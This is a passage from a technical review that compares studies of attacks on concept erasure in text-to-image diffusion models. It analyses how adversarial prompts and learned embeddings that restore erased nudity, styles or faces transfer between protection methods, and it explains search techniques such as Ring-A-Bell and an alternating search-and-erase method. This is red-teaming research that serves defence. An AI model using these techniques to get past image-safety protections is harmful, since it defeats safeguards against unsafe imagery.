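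If the 196 prompts in the matrix are typical of the 361, the transfer gain from ESD is at most about 51 points on SLD-Max and 28 on SLD-Strong. The SLD-Max gain is still substantial, but far below 94.90%. No similar calculation is possible for prompts transferred from SLD to ESD, because ESD could have blocked all 204.

SLD's design probably accounts for some of the remaining gain. At the Max setting, the threshold $\lambda$ is 1.0 and the scaling factor is very large, so the weight $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1 almost everywhere in the latent. With $\mu=1$ and the momentum term left out, the SLD equation simplifies to

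$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t,c_S)].$$

The user's prompt and the safety text now have equal weight, however strongly the prompt evokes nudity. The safety text also covers 20 kinds of content, including theft and cruelty, so nudity accounts for only part of its effect. A negative prompt uses the same bracketed term but starts from $\epsilon(z_t,c_S)$ instead of $\epsilon(z_t)$. This is consistent with what Schramowski and colleagues noted, that SLD-Max often behaves like a negative prompt.

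In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) similarly criticize the cap for preventing SLD from applying stronger guidance against a highly unsafe prompt. They also point out that below the cap, $\mu$ grows with the distance between the two predictions, so guidance is weakest where the image is closest to the unwanted concept. Their maps show that stronger settings spread the guidance over more of the image rather than concentrating it on the unsafe parts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) found that the original SLD was still vulnerable to prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk and from another attack, MMA-Diffusion. Its modified version of SLD cut the ASR of the MMA-Diffusion prompts by 80.8%.

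The searches also had different obstacles to overcome. P4D's search on ESD had to find text that worked despite ESD's altered weights. The searches labelled SLD-Max and SLD-Strong ran with guidance off, so they used the original v1.4 weights. They could succeed by finding another way to ask for the same picture, and nothing steered them away from wording that ESD was trained to suppress, so it is not surprising that few of their prompts worked on ESD.

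### A later matrix with a common starting point

Chin, who led the work on P4D, also led *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The team avoided the uneven baselines by starting only from prompts that had failed on all six of the protected models they studied, which left 466 prompts for nudity and 216 for violence. The no-attack rate was therefore zero on every target, apart from chance differences between runs.

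They had a language model rewrite each prompt in fluent English, using earlier successes as examples, instead of optimising tokens. They tested transfer between four of the six models: ESD, SLD-Max, AdvUnlearn and Receler, which adds trained eraser modules to the model. The table compares their results for ESD and SLD-Max with P4D's.

| Test | ESD prompts on SLD-Max | SLD-Max prompts on ESD |
|---|---|---|
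| P4D-N, nudity | 94.90% | 17.78% |
| P4D-K, nudity | 91.06% | 32.56% |
| Chin and colleagues, nudity | 53.67% | 45.76% |
| Chin and colleagues, violence | 40.99% | 58.91% |

The 77-point gap in P4D-N shrinks to 8 points for nudity, and the order reverses for violence. This is good evidence that guidance-based models are not always easier targets than fine-tuned ones. How much of P4D's gap came from the baselines is unclear, because the search method changed as well. A language model may tend to produce indirect descriptions that work on many models, while token optimisation may find strings that suit one model.

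The later matrix also gives stronger evidence of transfer between the two kinds of erasure. In each direction, around half of the nudity prompts that succeeded on one model also succeeded on the other, starting from requests that both models had blocked. But the matrix has no control for repeated attempts, so some of these successes may have come from retrying with any new wording.

AdvUnlearn, which changes the text encoder, was the hardest target. Between 13% and 22% of nudity prompts from the other three models worked on it, as did about 23% of violence prompts. These low rates could mean that the other models share a weakness in their unchanged encoder, but AdvUnlearn's general robustness could explain them just as well. It also resisted direct attack better than the others. The team's own search succeeded on it for 18.67% of nudity prompts, compared with 49.79% on ESD and 58.15% on SLD-Max.

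In direct attacks, too, whether ESD or SLD-Max seems weaker depends on the concept. When Zhang and colleagues ran P4D on both, its ASR was higher on SLD-Max for nudity (77.46%, versus 69.71% on ESD) but higher on ESD for violence (80.56%, versus 62.43% on SLD-Max). These figures include prompts that needed no attack.

### How the pooled test got its figures

The P4D paper also combined the successful prompts from all four protected models it tested and tried the whole collection on each. If several searches had succeeded on the same starting prompt, it kept the version with the highest toxicity score. In the P4D-N collection, 37.28% of the 405 prompts worked on all four models, compared with 31.93% of the 384 prompts in the P4D-K collection.

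The success rates on individual models add no new information to the matrix. The four P4D-N sets contain 406 prompts, one more than the collection. The successes on ESD add up to 196 + 16 + 11 + 26 = 249 of 406, compared with 248 of 405 in the pooled test. The other rates match in the same way. Each rate therefore includes the target model's own prompts, which had to succeed on that model to enter the collection. The last column excludes them.

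| Target | Rate for the whole collection | Rate for prompts from the other models |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 61.23% | 25% (53 of 210) |
| SLD-Max | 89.14% | 86% (272 of 316) |
| SLD-Strong | 90.37% | 89% (310 of 349) |
| Negative prompt | 54.81% | 47% (160 of 343) |

ESD's apparent vulnerability falls by more than half, because its own prompts made up almost half of the collection.

The share of prompts that worked on every model, 37.28% or 151 prompts, is new information, but it also depends on how many prompts came from each model. Of ESD's 196 prompts, 74 failed on the negative-prompt model, 10 on SLD-Max and 6 on SLD-Strong. Between 106 and 122 of them therefore worked on every model, depending on how much the failures overlapped, so ESD supplied at least 70% of the 151.

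Between 54% and 62% of ESD's prompts were universal in this sense, compared with 14% to 21% of the rest. A collection of prompts from only the two SLD models would have scored at most 18%, and an equal mix of the four sources at most 35%. The published figure is high because the search on ESD had the most starting prompts and the highest success rate, so it added many prompts that transfer well to the collection.

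P4D-K has the same imbalance, with 179 of its prompts coming from ESD. The published table's total of 384 is the sum of the four sets without removing duplicates, but its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 384. They fit a collection of 379, of which 121 worked on every model. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result.

In the later matrix by Chin and colleagues, between 8% and 14% of nudity prompts worked on all four models, depending on which model the prompts were found against. These rates are not directly comparable with the share that worked on every model in the P4D test, because AdvUnlearn was a harder target than any model in that test. But the lower rates are a better guide to how often a prompt found against one model will work on a varied group of others.

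### The results on plain Stable Diffusion and version 2.0

In the P4D matrix, 186 of the 196 prompts from ESD worked on SLD-Max, but only 159 worked on plain Stable Diffusion, which has no protection. Plain Stable Diffusion also scored lower than at least one SLD model on the prompts from SLD-Max and SLD-Strong. These results are hard to explain because safety guidance should reduce nudity, and in other tests it does. Yu and Moon tested plain Stable Diffusion and SLD-Max on four sets of risky prompts and averaged the results of four classifiers. Plain Stable Diffusion produced more unsafe images on every set, by 14 to 45 points.

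False positives on SLD-Max images are an unlikely cause, because people checked the flagged images. NudeNet may have missed more nudity in the images from plain Stable Diffusion, since nobody checked the images it passed. SLD-Max may also change the composition so much that it sometimes produces a different unsafe image, a problem that Yu and Moon observed. That could explain a few prompts, but probably not a net difference of 27. The high rates on the SLD models deserve some doubt until someone repeats the test, even apart from the missing baselines.

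P4D-N replaces the whole prompt, and the new text is evidently less reliable than the original at producing nudity on plain Stable Diffusion. Every starting prompt for ESD and SLD had produced nudity on that model, so its no-attack rate was 100%. The transfer gain was therefore −19 points for prompts from ESD, −44 for SLD-Max and −53 for SLD-Strong. The new prompts' success on a protected model can't be explained simply by more explicit wording that would work on any model.

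The negative-prompt model differs from the others in more than its form of protection. It uses Stable Diffusion v2.0 rather than v1.4, so it also has a different text encoder and filtered training data. Even so, 62.24% of the prompts from ESD worked on it, and 90.48% of its prompts worked on plain Stable Diffusion. Prompts that relied on quirks of one text encoder should have done worse. The P4D paper acknowledges that its prompts may contain sensitive words related to the target concept, which both encoders would recognise. The no-attack rate is missing, so it is impossible to tell how much the new tokens added.

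The transfer matrix from Chin and colleagues includes no closed-form method, so it can't show whether prompts transfer between such a method and either ESD or SLD. Direct attacks work on closed-form erasure, as the earlier results for UCE showed. Chin and colleagues also directly attacked RECE, another closed-form method, and succeeded for 30.12% of nudity prompts and 58.11% of violence prompts.

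## A comparison of four erasure methods in 2024

In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) erased nine concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 using four methods, including the closed-form method UCE as well as ESD, FMN and CA. For each concept, they searched for recovery inputs on each of the four erased models and tried every input on all four. The concepts were dogs, English springer spaniels, cars, Jeeps, nudity, the styles of Van Gogh and Marc Chagall, and the faces of Barack Obama and Emma Watson.

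The experiment, published in April 2024, also tested both kinds of recovery input on the same models. The researchers used UnlearnDiffAtk to find prompts and the textual inversion attack from Pham and colleagues to find embeddings. Nine concepts and 12 pairings of a source with a different target gave 108 transfer tests for each kind of input. The transfer gain was at least 20 points in 64 of the tests with embeddings and in only 11 of those with prompts.

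Han and colleagues used ESD-u for nudity and ESD-x for everything else, so for most concepts UCE, ESD and CA all changed only the cross-attention layers. The researchers scored dogs and cars with YOLOv3, an object detector, and springers and Jeeps with an ImageNet classifier. For styles, they used the classifier from Zhang and colleagues and counted only its top prediction. They used NudeNet for nudity and GIPHY's celebrity detector for faces. Most of the percentages are consistent with 100 images per test. With that many images, two rates near 50% can differ by as much as 14 points by chance.

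### Prompts that worked on dogs

The table gives the ASR of recovery prompts for two of the concepts, with white-box rates where the source and target match.

| Concept | Source of the prompts | Tried on UCE | ESD | FMN | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | None (no-attack rate) | 0% | 16% | 65% | 12% |
| | UCE | 29% | 66% | 72% | 44% |
| | ESD | 37% | 57% | 64% | 62% |
| | FMN | 1% | 25% | 70% | 14% |
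| | CA | 16% | 43% | 71% | 52% |
| Nudity | None (no-attack rate) | 0% | 10.4% | 56.0% | 2.2% |
| | UCE | 1.4% | 11.3% | 79.4% | 7.8% |
| | ESD | 0.7% | 13.5% | 75.9% | 3.5% |
| | FMN | 0% | 5.7% | 68.8% | 3.5% |
| | CA | 2.1% | 12.1% | 68.1% | 5.7% |

Dog prompts found on ESD succeeded on UCE 37% of the time, compared with 29% for prompts found on UCE itself. Prompts from UCE also did better on ESD than ESD's own, and prompts from ESD did better on CA than CA's own. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the best transferred prompts worked about as well as those from a white-box search. This is good evidence that prompts can transfer between closed-form and fine-tuning erasure, at least for dogs.

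FMN was a poor target for measuring transfer because it still generated dogs 65% of the time without an attack. The search on FMN therefore had little erasure to overcome, so the strings it found can serve as a rough substitute for the random-text control that the experiment lacks. They added 1 point on UCE, 2 on CA and 9 on ESD. The 50-point gains from using UCE's prompts on ESD and ESD's on CA therefore can't come just from putting some text in front of the prompt.

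The same check had a different result for cars, where strings from FMN raised the rate on ESD from 21% to 62%, while ESD's own strings raised it only to 46%. Random text had already made a large difference on ESD in the nudity tests by Zhang and colleagues. Six of the 11 large gains for prompts were on ESD, so some of those six may have depended little on the particular string.

Dogs were probably an easy case because YOLOv3 accepts any breed and many words other than "dog" suggest a dog. For English springers, no prompt gained more than 1 point on any model, but that test required the classifier to pick the exact breed from 1,000 ImageNet classes. A prompt that brought back dogs in general would mostly have failed it, even though the same prompt would have passed the YOLOv3 test.

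Han and colleagues conclude that narrower concepts are easier to erase and harder to restore. Their results for Jeeps, which appear only in the appendix, don't fit this conclusion well. Prompts from ESD raised the rate on UCE from 4% to 24%, and prompts from CA raised the rate on ESD from 4% to 27%. The white-box search raised the rate on CA from 0% to 61%.

In the nudity tests, strings from UCE succeeded only 1.4% of the time on UCE, yet they raised the success rate on FMN from 56.0% to 79.4%, which was higher than FMN's own white-box rate. The strings may have contained words related to nudity that UCE blocked and FMN did not, or any extra text may easily disturb FMN's erasure. Testing random strings would have helped to separate these explanations.

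Zhang and colleagues found a transfer gain of −6 points when they tried nudity prompts from ESD on FMN. Here the gain is about +20, although Han and colleagues used an FMN model that Zhang and colleagues had supplied. The no-attack rates appear to cover 134 images and the prompt results 141, but the seven extra images could not explain the gain, because the no-attack rate would have been only 58% even if all seven had shown nudity without an attack. More likely, the two teams scored or generated the images differently, since Zhang and colleagues measured a no-attack rate of 88% for FMN.

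### Prompts that failed on their own source

For Van Gogh and Obama, no prompt scored above 1% on any of the four models, including the one it came from. For Chagall and Watson, no gain was larger than 1 point. These results are weak evidence about transfer, because a prompt that fails on its source model can't be used to test whether its effect transfers to others.

They also conflict with other white-box results for Van Gogh. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same attack, judged by the same classifier, had success rates ranging from 32% on ESD to 94% on UCE. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to rewrite prompts, rewarding it when its text helped the erased model predict the noise in a target picture. Its success rates were 44% on ESD, 68% on FMN, 74% on CA and 96% on UCE, although it counted a success if any of several prompts worked.

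Differences between the erased models partly explain this. The UCE model that Zhang and colleagues tested still drew Van Gogh's style for 62% of prompts without an attack, while the one from Han and colleagues never did. The gap is similar for nudity. *ReLAPSe* gives UnlearnDiffAtk a rate of 79.58% on a UCE model with a no-attack rate of 21.83%. The corresponding rates in this comparison are 1.4% and 0%.

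The searches probably differed as well. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for each prompt and kept its original random seed, so each string only had to work for one picture. Han and colleagues don't report how many strings they searched for or whether they tested them with new seeds. A string that has to work for many prompts and seeds will succeed less often. This could help explain why Han and colleagues' white-box rate for nudity on ESD was 13.5%, compared with 76% in the earlier tests. The no-attack rates were much closer, at 10.4% and 20.4%.

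Results from Ring-A-Bell, another attack in the same comparison, suggest that UnlearnDiffAtk could have performed better. Ring-A-Bell finds prompts without using an erased model. It compares the text encoder's output for prompts with and without a concept, then searches for tokens that reproduce the difference. For nudity, it succeeded 31.9% of the time on ESD and 51.1% on CA, compared with UnlearnDiffAtk's white-box rates of 13.5% and 5.7%. Working prompts therefore existed for both models, but UnlearnDiffAtk missed most of them despite having full access to the weights.

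Ring-A-Bell succeeded at most 3% of the time on Van Gogh and 0% on Obama. Kolton and colleagues cite similar figures for Van Gogh from another team, 0% on ESD and 2% on FMN. But typed prompts can evidently restore Van Gogh's style on all four types of model when the search for them is good enough. It is unknown whether such prompts would transfer, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kolton and colleagues tried their Van Gogh prompts across erasure methods. Neither team tested faces, so there is even less evidence about those.

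### Uneven transfer of embeddings

The table gives the ASR for embeddings learned on each erased model. The no-attack rates are the same as above for dogs and nudity, and zero on all four models for Van Gogh and Obama.

| Concept | Source of the embedding | Tried on UCE | ESD | FMN | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | UCE | 82% | 80% | 70% | 91% |
| | ESD | 78% | 94% | 70% | 91% |
| | FMN | 86% | 93% | 82% | 90% |
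| | CA | 82% | 78% | 74% | 98% |
| Nudity | UCE | 20.9% | 60.4% | 82.8% | 50.0% |
| | ESD | 3.7% | 70.1% | 79.1% | 42.5% |
| | FMN | 1.5% | 34.3% | 70.9% | 19.4% |
| | CA | 5.2% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 64.9% |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 31% | 3% | 3% | 19% |
| | ESD | 34% | 32% | 9% | 81% |
| | FMN | 1% | 9% | 51% | 60% |
| | CA | 26% | 3% | 1% | 44% |
| Obama | UCE | 56% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| | ESD | 67% | 18% | 6% | 59% |
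| | FMN | 0% | 5% | 56% | 47% |
| | CA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 41% |

Dog embeddings worked on all four methods. For Obama, the result depended heavily on which method the embedding came from and which it was used on. The embedding from ESD restored his face in 67% of images on UCE. The embedding from FMN never restored it on UCE, though it did in 56% of images on FMN and 47% on CA.

Embeddings also transferred poorly between FMN and UCE for other concepts. Embeddings from FMN scored between 0% and 5% on UCE for Jeeps, nudity, Van Gogh, Obama and Watson. For Jeeps, embeddings from ESD and CA scored 81% and 73% on the same UCE model. In the opposite direction, embeddings from UCE scored 3% or less on FMN for Van Gogh, Obama and Watson. Han and colleagues report no repeated searches, so an unlucky embedding could explain any one of these low scores, but it is unlikely to explain low scores across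 several concepts.

For nudity, embeddings from the other three models almost never worked on UCE, with rates of 5.2% or less, but UCE's own embedding raised the rate on each of those models by at least 26 points. An embedding can therefore transfer well from a model on which other models' embeddings rarely work. ESD was similar for Obama. Its embedding worked only 18% of the time on ESD itself, but 59% on CA and 67% on UCE.

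Transferred embeddings sometimes exceeded the target model's white-box rate. The Van Gogh embedding from ESD scored 81% on CA, compared with 44% for CA's own, and the Watson embedding from CA scored 86.5% on UCE, compared with 57.5% for UCE's own. Textual inversion doesn't directly maximise the share of outputs that a classifier accepts, so it can produce a mediocre vector even when a much better one exists.

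The uneven transfer also bears on the concern that an embedding simply adds a face learned from the example images. If the embedding from FMN contained a complete description of Obama that any version of Stable Diffusion could follow, it should have worked on UCE. Its effect must therefore depend partly on the model's weights. The embedding may reactivate something that FMN left in place and UCE removed, or it may exploit a peculiarity of FMN's altered weights. The matrix can't separate these explanations, though the embedding's 47% success on CA makes a peculiarity of FMN alone less likely.

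### Clusters of embeddings

To explain the failures, Han and colleagues plotted embeddings for Obama from the original model and the four erased ones. Each model's embeddings tended to cluster separately. They suggest that vectors that produce a concept are most common around the embedding of its name, which they call a high-density region. Most erasure methods use the name to specify what to remove, so they mostly disable this region. A search on the original model tends to get stuck there and returns a vector that erasure has disabled. On this view, the vectors that survive many kinds of erasure lie further out, in low-density regions.

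The idea is plausible, but nobody measured the density. Han and colleagues write that the concept's vectors "may conform to a specific distribution" and infer the rest from how erasure works. They don't report distances from the name's embedding or how often independent searches end in each region. They also don't explain how they reduced vectors with hundreds of dimensions to a two-dimensional plot, or whether the points come from separate searches. If the points are successive stages of one search per model, they would form clusters anyway, because each vector is a small step from the last. Several searches on the same model from different starting points would show whether the clusters come from differences between the models or from the search process.

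The clusters also predict transfer poorly. Han and colleagues describe the ESD and UCE clusters as separate, yet ESD's Obama embedding worked better on UCE than UCE's own did. Distance from the name doesn't guarantee transfer either. An embedding that works on FMN is presumably unaffected by whatever FMN did to the name, but it can still score 0% on UCE. Each method must disable some vectors that the others leave working.

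Some evidence suggests that searches needn't get stuck near the name. The 50 Van Gogh embeddings in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* had almost no similarity to the embedding of his name. The starting point of a search may matter a great deal, though, and Han and colleagues don't specify theirs. Their results also include an exception, in which Obama embeddings from the original model overlapped with those from CA in the plot and restored his face on CA.

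### Searching and erasing in turn

The explanation led to a new search method that uses only the original model. Textual inversion first finds a vector that produces the concept. Fine-tuning then changes the model so that this vector stops working, and the search continues on the changed model. Repeating the two steps is meant to drive the search away from the vectors that erasure methods would remove. Han and colleagues write this as a contest over the noise-prediction error:

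$$\min_v\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)\|^2.$$

As before, $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $c_v$ is the encoding of a prompt that contains the new word. The search changes the vector $v$ to reduce the error, and the erasure step changes the weights $\theta$ to increase it.

Increasing the error without limit would wreck the model, because the noise predictions could become arbitrarily bad. The researchers instead choose a harmless prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ and train the model to give that prediction for $v$. The triangle inequality explains why this should also increase the error:

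$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)\|\;\ge\;\|\epsilon-\tilde\epsilon\|-\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)-\tilde\epsilon\|.$$

Bringing the model's prediction closer to $\tilde\epsilon$ raises the lower bound on the error, as long as $\tilde\epsilon$ stays some distance from the true noise. Han and colleagues set $\tilde\epsilon$ to the model's own prediction for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of".

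Suppose the true noise at one point is 0.6. The model predicts 0.5 with the vector and 0.2 with the neutral prompt, so the vector reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.1. After a perfect erasure step, the model predicts 0.2 in both cases, so the error with the vector returns to 0.4 and the search has to find another vector that reduces it. This form of erasure removes the vector's advantage over a neutral prompt, a more modest aim than reaching the maximum in the formula.

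The derivation assumes that the neutral prediction stays far enough from the true noise. This may often be false, since diffusion models can predict much of the noise without a useful prompt. The lower limit would then guarantee very little, although the step would still work for erasure. To save memory, the researchers also take the neutral prediction from the model being changed rather than a stored copy of the original, and assume that the changing model's neutral images stay intact.

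This step closely resembles CA, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, except that CA needs someone to choose a broader anchor concept. The attacker is in effect making a fifth erased model and searching on it before the erasure is finished. This requires the original weights, but not access to any target model or knowledge of how its developers erased the concept. All four targets in the experiment are altered copies of that original v1.4 model and use the same text encoder.

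### Results of the alternating search

The table gives the success rates for embeddings from the new search. The average gain is calculated after subtracting each target's no-attack rate. The last column gives the highest average for embeddings from a single erased model, an average that includes that model's own white-box rate.

| Concept | UCE | ESD | FMN | CA | Average | Average gain | Best single source |
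|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 96% | 98% | 84% | 100% | 94.5% | 71.3 | 87.8% (FMN) |
| Nudity | 41.8% | 72.4% | 87.3% | 58.2% | 64.9% | 47.8 | 53.5% (UCE) |
| Obama | 39% | 32% | 81% | 70% | 55.5% | 55.5 | 37.5% (ESD) |
| Van Gogh | 38% | 34% | 54% | 55% | 45.3% | 45.3 | 39.0% (ESD) |

Nudity has a higher average than Obama only because FMN often drew nudity without an attack. By average gain, the order reverses.

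The new embeddings were more reliable across models, but they weren't the best on every model. For Obama and Van Gogh, every embedding from a single erased model scored below 10% on at least one other model, while the new ones never scored below 32%. But on UCE, the new Obama embedding scored 39%, compared with 67% for the one from ESD, and on CA, the new Van Gogh embedding scored 55%, compared with 81%. The new embeddings' lead in average score over the best single source was almost zero for cars (97.0% against 96.5%) and small for Watson (66.4% against 62.6%).

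Success rates varied widely in further tests on artists and celebrities. The embedding for Angelina Jolie succeeded in 70.5% of images on FMN and 99.0% on CA, whereas Tom Cruise's succeeded in only 23.0% on FMN and 28.5% on ESD. Monet's style was harder to restore, with rates from 9% to 29%. But his embedding worked in only half of the images even on the unerased model, where his name worked every time, so some of the failure comes from a poor embedding rather than from erasure. Picasso's rate of 16% on UCE understates the recovery, because the classifier recognised his style in only 30% of the unerased model's images even when the prompt used his name.

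To test whether alternating the two steps was necessary, Han and colleagues searched for face embeddings on the original model with and without the erasure step. Every 200 rounds, they tried the current embedding on the erased models and recorded the celebrity detector's average score. The scores gradually rose with the erasure step, but without it the embeddings mostly failed, except on CA.

This is decent evidence that the erasure step helps, but it doesn't confirm the explanation about density. The search may succeed because it runs on a model fine-tuned in much the same way as the targets. A vector that survives repeated erasure in that model might well survive ESD or CA, wherever it lies. The repeated searches in *SuMa* also give some reason to doubt that later rounds reach a separate region, since the later embeddings depended on the same subspace as the first three. Researchers could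 test the density explanation directly by comparing vectors from ordinary and alternating searches at equal distances from the name. If distance explains the transfer, both groups should transfer equally well.

The reported rates may also be somewhat too high, because the search returns a set of candidate embeddings rather than one. Han and colleagues write that the set includes the transferable embedding, but give no rule for finding it. If they picked the candidate that did best on the four erased models, they used information that an attacker without access to those models would not have. Picking the best candidate would raise the rate only modestly if the candidates differed only by chance. With 100 images and ten candidates that each truly succeed 40% of the time, the best would score about 47% or 48% on average. Real differences between candidates could matter much more, since the ablation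 shows that some stages of the search yield far better embeddings than others.

An attacker who can load embeddings into the target and see the results could make the same selection by trial and error. This is realistic, but a fair comparison would give every method the same number of tries. It would also choose the embedding using some erased models and report its success on others.

### Learned vectors and typed prompts

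The success of these embeddings doesn't show how often typed prompts would succeed. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{14}$ possible three-token strings. That is a huge number to search, but far fewer options than a vector of 768 freely adjustable numbers allows. Han and colleagues give this restriction as the reason faces were hard to restore with prompts. A vector can be tuned to one person's features, but a string is limited to what its tokens already evoke.

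The researchers' explanation of transfer makes it even less certain that their results for vectors apply to prompts. If the most transferable vectors lie far from the concept's name, there may be no ordinary token near them. A combination of tokens might still have the same effect, because the text encoder blends each token with those before it. The researchers didn't try to turn their successful vectors into text, so the experiment doesn't show whether this is possible.

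The erased models also ranked differently under embeddings than under typed prompts. On UCE, the alternating search restored nudity in 41.8% of images, while none of the typed prompts in the comparison exceeded 2.1%. On CA, Ring-A-Bell's typed prompts reached 51.1%, higher than the embeddings from UCE, ESD or FMN and close to the 58.2% from the alternating search. Testing only embeddings would therefore have overstated the risk from these typed attacks much more on UCE than on CA.

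The more consistent results from later work also concern embedding vectors rather than typed prompts. For example, *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a nudity embedding from one erased model that remained useful in safety guidance for others. Such findings are relevant to open models and to what erasure leaves in the weights, but they show little about a service that accepts only text. Transfer tests with typed prompts, such as those between ESD and SLD-Max, are more relevant to such a service.

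## Fixed prompt sets used to test newer erasure methods, 2024 to 2026

Once a team has found a set of typed recovery prompts, other teams can run the same text on a new erasure method. This takes a few seconds per prompt, far less than a fresh search. Papers on new methods often include such a replay to test robustness. The replay also tests transfer, because the search didn't use the model being tested. These replays compare all three kinds of erasure on the same typed prompts, which the matrices from Chin and colleagues don't do.

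### Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, added the average difference $\hat c$ between encodings with and without a concept, at strength $\eta$, to the encoding $f(P)$ of an ordinary prompt. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the best candidates over many rounds, then looks for a string of real tokens $p$ whose encoding is close to the sum:

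$$\min_p\;\big\|f(p)-[f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\,]\big\|^2.$$

According to *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), MMA-Diffusion uses gradients to find text whose encoding is close to the target prompt's and far from the original's. MMA-Diffusion's published set contains 1,000 prompts for explicit images.

Ring-A-Bell's only source model is the text encoder, so *Dark Miner* (2024) classes it as a black-box attack that works for any model.

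### Which results count as transfer

"Ring-A-Bell" in a results table can refer to quite different prompts, because researchers often run the procedure themselves. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RECE, applies its own version of the procedure to the nudity prompts from Zhang and colleagues. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the I2P prompts that scored highest for nudity on Stable Diffusion v2.1, and for birds it uses 100 prompts from a language model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 80 prompts for each of six concepts. Sun and colleagues use three published Ring-A-Bell sets, with 16, 38 and 77 tokens per prompt. *FlowErase-RL* uses the same three sets on a newer type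 of image generator.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) gives Ring-A-Bell results for the unerased model and four existing methods. All five figures match those from Gong and colleagues to the last decimal, so they were almost certainly reprinted rather than measured again. Only the 29.6% for the paper's own method is new. *CE-SDWV* (2025) also reprints earlier results, for UnlearnDiffAtk, but its caption gives their source.

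Most of these papers also include attacks that are not replays.

| Study | Replayed prompts | Results left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell | P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which searched on each target |
| Meng and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion's separate attack on image in-painting |
| Sun and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion; Ring-A-Bell-16, -38 and -77 | P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, because the paper doesn't say where the searches ran |
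| Shi and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell | The five reprinted figures |
| Li and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell | P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, RECALL and IVO, which searched on each target |

RECALL searches for an input image and IVO for starting noise, so neither would produce a typed prompt anyway.

### The same prompts on three kinds of erasure

The table gives success rates for replayed prompts. The last column averages the rates for nudity, Van Gogh's style and four object classes. The other columns cover nudity only.

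| Method | Kind | Ring-A-Bell, v1.4 (Gong and colleagues) | Ring-A-Bell, v2.1 (Meng and colleagues) | Ring-A-Bell-16, v1.5 (Sun and colleagues) | MMA-Diffusion, v1.5 (Sun and colleagues) | Ring-A-Bell, six concepts, v1.4 (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 69.72% | 71% | 59.55% | 53.73% | 18.54% |
| CA | Fine-tuning | 25.35% | 32% | – | – | – |
| UCE | Closed-form | 33.10% | – | 73.03% | 66.48% | 23.33% |
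| RECE | Closed-form | 13.38% | 3% | – | – | 4.79% |
| MACE | Closed-form and fine-tuning | – | 11% | – | – | – |
| SLD-Max | Guidance-based | 66.20% | 9% | – | – | – |

RECE resisted replayed prompts better than ESD in all three studies that tested both, by 14 to 68 points. The rankings of the other methods were less consistent. UCE did much better than ESD in the tests by Gong and colleagues but worse in the other two studies. SLD-Max was nearly as vulnerable as ESD in one study and nearly as resistant as RECE in another.

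The SLD-Max results come from quite different setups. Meng and colleagues replaced SLD-Max's standard safety text with their own list of concepts to erase, used a different base model, and counted only exposed buttocks, breasts, genitals and anuses. Any of these choices could have lowered the rate.

When Sun and colleagues replayed MMA-Diffusion and all three Ring-A-Bell sets on the same erased models, the choice of prompt set made little difference to how the erasure methods ranked. UCE did worse than ESD on all four sets, and ConceptPrune, which disables neurons linked to the concept, did better than both. The differences in ranking between studies therefore probably come more from how each team built and scored its models than from the prompts.

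Sun and colleagues also calculate their percentages by dividing the number of nude images after erasure by the number before it, rather than by the number of attempts. The MMA-Diffusion results fit a starting count of 549, so the unerased model apparently drew nudity for only 549 of the 1,000 prompts. As a share of attempts, ESD's 53.73% would then be 29.5% (295 images), and UCE's 66.48% would be 36.5%. The Ring-A-Bell-16 results fit a starting count of 89. If that set has one prompt for each of the 95 nudity prompts that Hsu and colleagues selected, dividing by attempts lowers ESD's rate only from 60% to 56%.

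### Subtracting the no-attack rates

The disagreement over UCE and ESD mostly disappears when the comparison uses transfer gain. On ordinary I2P prompts, Sun and colleagues found rates of 34.92% for ESD and 63.17% for UCE, relative to the unerased model. The rates for MMA-Diffusion prompts were therefore 19 points higher than for ordinary prompts on ESD, but only 3 points higher on UCE. For Ring-A-Bell-16, the differences were 25 and 10 points.

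Gong and colleagues give no comparable baselines, but earlier tests on the same prompts found no-attack rates of 20.42% for ESD and 21.83% for UCE. With those baselines, the gains would be about 49 points for ESD and 11 for UCE. In the results from Li and colleagues, replaying the prompts raised the rate by 5 points on ESD and lowered it by 8 on UCE.

These baselines are rough because the I2P prompts are not the original versions of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, and the baselines for Gong and colleagues' study come from other teams' models. Still, in all three studies, replayed prompts raised rates further above baseline on ESD than on UCE. UCE's high rates in two of the studies seem to come mainly from incomplete erasure, which ordinary prompts also expose.

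The results from Li and colleagues are otherwise weak evidence about resistance. Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded less often than ordinary prompts, averaging 4.8% against 8.0% for RECE and 1.7% against 6.5% for AdvUnlearn, which changes the text encoder. The images also matched the original requests poorly, so the search may have produced prompts that no longer described the concept. A Ring-A-Bell result for the unerased model would have shown whether the prompts worked without erasure.

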